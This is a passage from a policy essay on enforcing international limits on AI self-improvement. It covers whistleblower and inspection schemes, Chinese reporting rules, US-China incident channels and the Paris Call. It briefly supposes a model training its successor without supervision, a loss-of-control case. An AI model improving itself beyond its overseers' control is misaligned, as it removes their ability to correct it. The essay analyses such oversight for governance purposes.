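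Baker and colleagues concentrate on verification. Their programme of compulsory visits to an inspector's office, described earlier, is even more useful against a state than against a company, because the secret police learn nothing from seeing someone walk in when everyone has to go. If the state stopped the visits, that would be a warning, because inspectors could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

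The visits would be one of six layers of verification. Three are technical and would need more research before states could trust them. States could begin the other three, whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence, with relatively little preparation. A state that frightens its scientists may defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, although Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If each of the three human layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, together they would catch 87.5 per cent of violations. If whistleblowing and interviews always failed together, the figure would fall to 75 per cent.

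They concede that whistleblowing may fail if the accomplices are few and loyal. A state can choose accomplices for their loyalty, and it can also leave the staff of a secret laboratory off the list of people who make the visits. Inspectors would therefore need an independent way to find out who works on AI.

The third proposal, also from MIRI, is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In it, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the cheaters are well-resourced states. They would add asylum for whistleblowers and surveillance-resistant communication channels. They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for later ones.

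Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and say that both have strong precedent. The Soviet case makes that look optimistic, though Soviet scientists had no office to visit and no promise of asylum. Scher and Thiergart also list several things that could defeat verification more generally, including progress in algorithms, training spread across many small sites, and a monitored country that refuses to take part.

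Asylum helps only people who can leave their country. In 2025 news outlets reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Asylum also gives people a reason to make false claims. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government used his story to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted that he had made it up. When one state acts on a false report about another, the consequences can be far worse than an unnecessary audit.

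A more basic difficulty is that each government would have to legalise something it now punishes as spying. The American law that protects whistleblowers at federal contractors does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, and the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Under China's criminal law, passing state secrets abroad can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed a nuclear disarmament treaty that would require every state to give its citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international body. No nuclear power has agreed to such a clause.

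### Where national law stops

Without a treaty, all a country can do is apply its own laws to foreigners. Suppose the developer in the earlier hospital case were Chinese and the patient had died in California. An American court would probably accept the case if the developer had sold the model to the hospital. It might refuse if the hospital had downloaded the model's weights for free, because the developer would have had no dealings with anyone in the state.

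The family would then need evidence. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give foreign courts any data stored in China without official permission, so access to internal records, a major advantage of suing in America, would depend on the Chinese government. If the family won, it might still not collect the full award, because the two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but guidance from the Supreme People's Court allows them to refuse punitive damages far above the actual loss, and Weil relies on punitive damages to deter catastrophes.

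The family would have to overcome all of these obstacles to be paid, so the probabilities multiply. If it had a 70 per cent chance of getting the case heard, a 50 per cent chance of then winning it and a 20 per cent chance of then collecting the money, the developer's expected payment would be 7 per cent of the damages.

Plaintiffs have almost no chance of collecting damages from a foreign government. Countries are generally immune from suit in one another's courts, with exceptions for commercial dealings and a few other matters. Missouri sued China over the Covid-19 pandemic and in March 2025 won a judgment of about $24 billion because China had hoarded protective equipment. China took no part in the case and rejects the judgment.

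American protection for whistleblowers also tends not to apply abroad. Meng-Lin Liu, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens in China, reported suspected bribery and lost his job. In 2014 a US appeals court held that the relevant ban on retaliation did not apply outside the United States. Whistleblowers abroad can still receive rewards, however, and the same year the SEC awarded more than $30 million to one living in another country. A government that wanted reports from foreign laboratories could offer similar rewards, though the laboratories' own governments would probably treat anyone who accepted one as a spy.

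A country has more influence over foreign companies that want its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to developers elsewhere if they put their models on the European market, and regulators can fine a company and restrict or withdraw its model. But in January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Losing access to a market might hurt a company that sells subscriptions, but not a military laboratory, which has no foreign customers.

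State backing weakens deterrence through every term of the formula given earlier. A government can make detection less likely by classifying the work, reimburse any fine, and raise the gain from a violation by buying the result. Its regulator is also unlikely to investigate a project that the leadership has ordered. This applies to the United States as much as to China, so a limit that binds only private companies would still allow a secret state programme in either country.

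### What China requires

China has strict rules on reporting some incidents, with much shorter deadlines than the American laws. But none of the main Chinese rules would require a developer to report that a model had trained its successor.

| Chinese rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Would it cover an unsupervised successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on security vulnerabilities (2021) | Security flaws in its network products | 2 days | No |
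| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Illegal content that its service produces | Promptly | No; research that a company does not offer to the public is exempt |
| Measures on cybersecurity incidents (November 2025) | Serious incidents, such as a leak of data on more than a million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Only if it caused damage on that scale |

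The 2025 measures allow officials to reduce or waive penalties for a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. Kaplow and Shavell analysed a similar policy of lower penalties for those who confess.

Chinese law on whistleblowing is scattered. The constitution gives citizens the right to complain about officials and forbids retaliation, and the work safety law lets anyone report hidden dangers. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations. But in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of Covid-19. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory could probably report a company to the authorities with some safety if the leadership wanted limits on AI self-improvement enforced.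 Reporting a project the leadership supported, or telling a foreigner about either, would be far more dangerous.

New legislation may change China's rules on AI incidents. The country still has no dedicated national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law, with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Those standards could cover systems that a company develops and uses only internally, which the 2023 measures exempt. Developers and operators would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to lighten the burden, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

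Chinese officials had made this promise before. The State Council had put an AI law in its legislative plan in 2023, and ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that the planning agency had pledged in July 2026 to speed it up. Officials had not said whether the law would limit self-improvement. If it did, China might enforce it at home faster than the United States could, because Chinese officials can stop a company's work without years of litigation. Foreign governments would still have little way of knowing whether the work had stopped.

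### Alerts between governments

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

The announcement left important details open. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the next topic should be what developers must do before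 they release a system, but for self-improvement, release would again be too late.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government is also unlikely to use an alert channel to report its own secret programme. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. Swedish monitors had detected the radiation before Moscow disclosed the accident, so a state that hid a later one could expect others to notice. Other countries could not detect a model improving itself in a closed laboratory this way, because it emits nothing they could measure.

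The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron's government presented on 9 November 2026, touches on most of the mechanisms examined here. In the text from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and about warning signs that precede serious harm. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure, confidential channels they can use without fear of retaliation, and recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model during training and internal use.

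The language on alerts is weak, since the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and set no deadline. The text mentions risks from growing autonomy and loss of control, but it does not name self-improvement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

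Six countries signed the Paris Call at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. No Chinese company appears on either list. Britain's signature may matter most for insiders, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Britain sets up the promised channel, DeepMind's staff there could use it even if Google never signs.

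### Would rivals accept a limit on these terms?

Rivals accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, after advisers told him that they had limited military value for a country with nuclear arms. Governments wanted better evidence of compliance when they valued the weapons more. The missile agreements of 1972 relied on satellites, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on inspectors at the other side's bases. The US and Chinese governments both regard advanced AI as a source of national power, which makes it more like missiles than biological weapons in this respect.

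The amount of assurance a government needs also depends on how much it fears the technology. Suppose the two racing laboratories in the earlier example are countries. Each starts with a 50 per cent suspicion that the other is cheating, then hears nothing from the other's insiders. If insiders report 5 per cent of violations, as the fraud studies suggest, this silence lowers the suspicion only to 49 per cent. If they report 30 per cent, it falls to 41 per cent. A clean result from an inspection regime that catches 95 per cent of violations would lower it to 5 per cent. The table compares these figures with the highest suspicion at which a country would still prefer to hold back.

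| Risk of disaster that both countries see | Highest suspicion at which holding back is still better | Silence, if insiders report 5% (suspicion 49%) | Silence, if insiders report 30% (suspicion 41%) | Clean inspection (suspicion 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |
| 15% | 43% | Not enough | Just enough | Enough |
| 20% | 60% | Enough | Enough | Enough |

At a 20 per cent risk, the two countries would hold back even without whistleblowers, because neither wants to build the system if there is a fair chance that the other will not. At 10 per cent, only inspections would get them to hold back. Whistleblowers would change the outcome only at risks in a narrow range between these, and only if they were much more willing to talk than employees at fraudulent companies or Soviet weapons scientists. The payoffs are invented, but in general, rivals who are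 less afraid of the technology itself need more proof that the other is complying.

The American position in late 2026 was nearer the top of the table. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". But in September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A leader who thinks mainly about keeping a lead is unlikely to give it up just because a rival has made a promise and none of the rival's engineers has reported a violation.

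An agreement weaker than a ban would need less trust. For example, two governments could promise only to tell each other when a developer started a very large automated training run. If one cheated, the other would lose some information but would not lose the race. Such an agreement would prevent much less than a ban, but it would give both sides practice in checking each other's statements. The staff visits and interviews that Baker and colleagues propose could start while engineers were still developing the technical methods that a ban would require.
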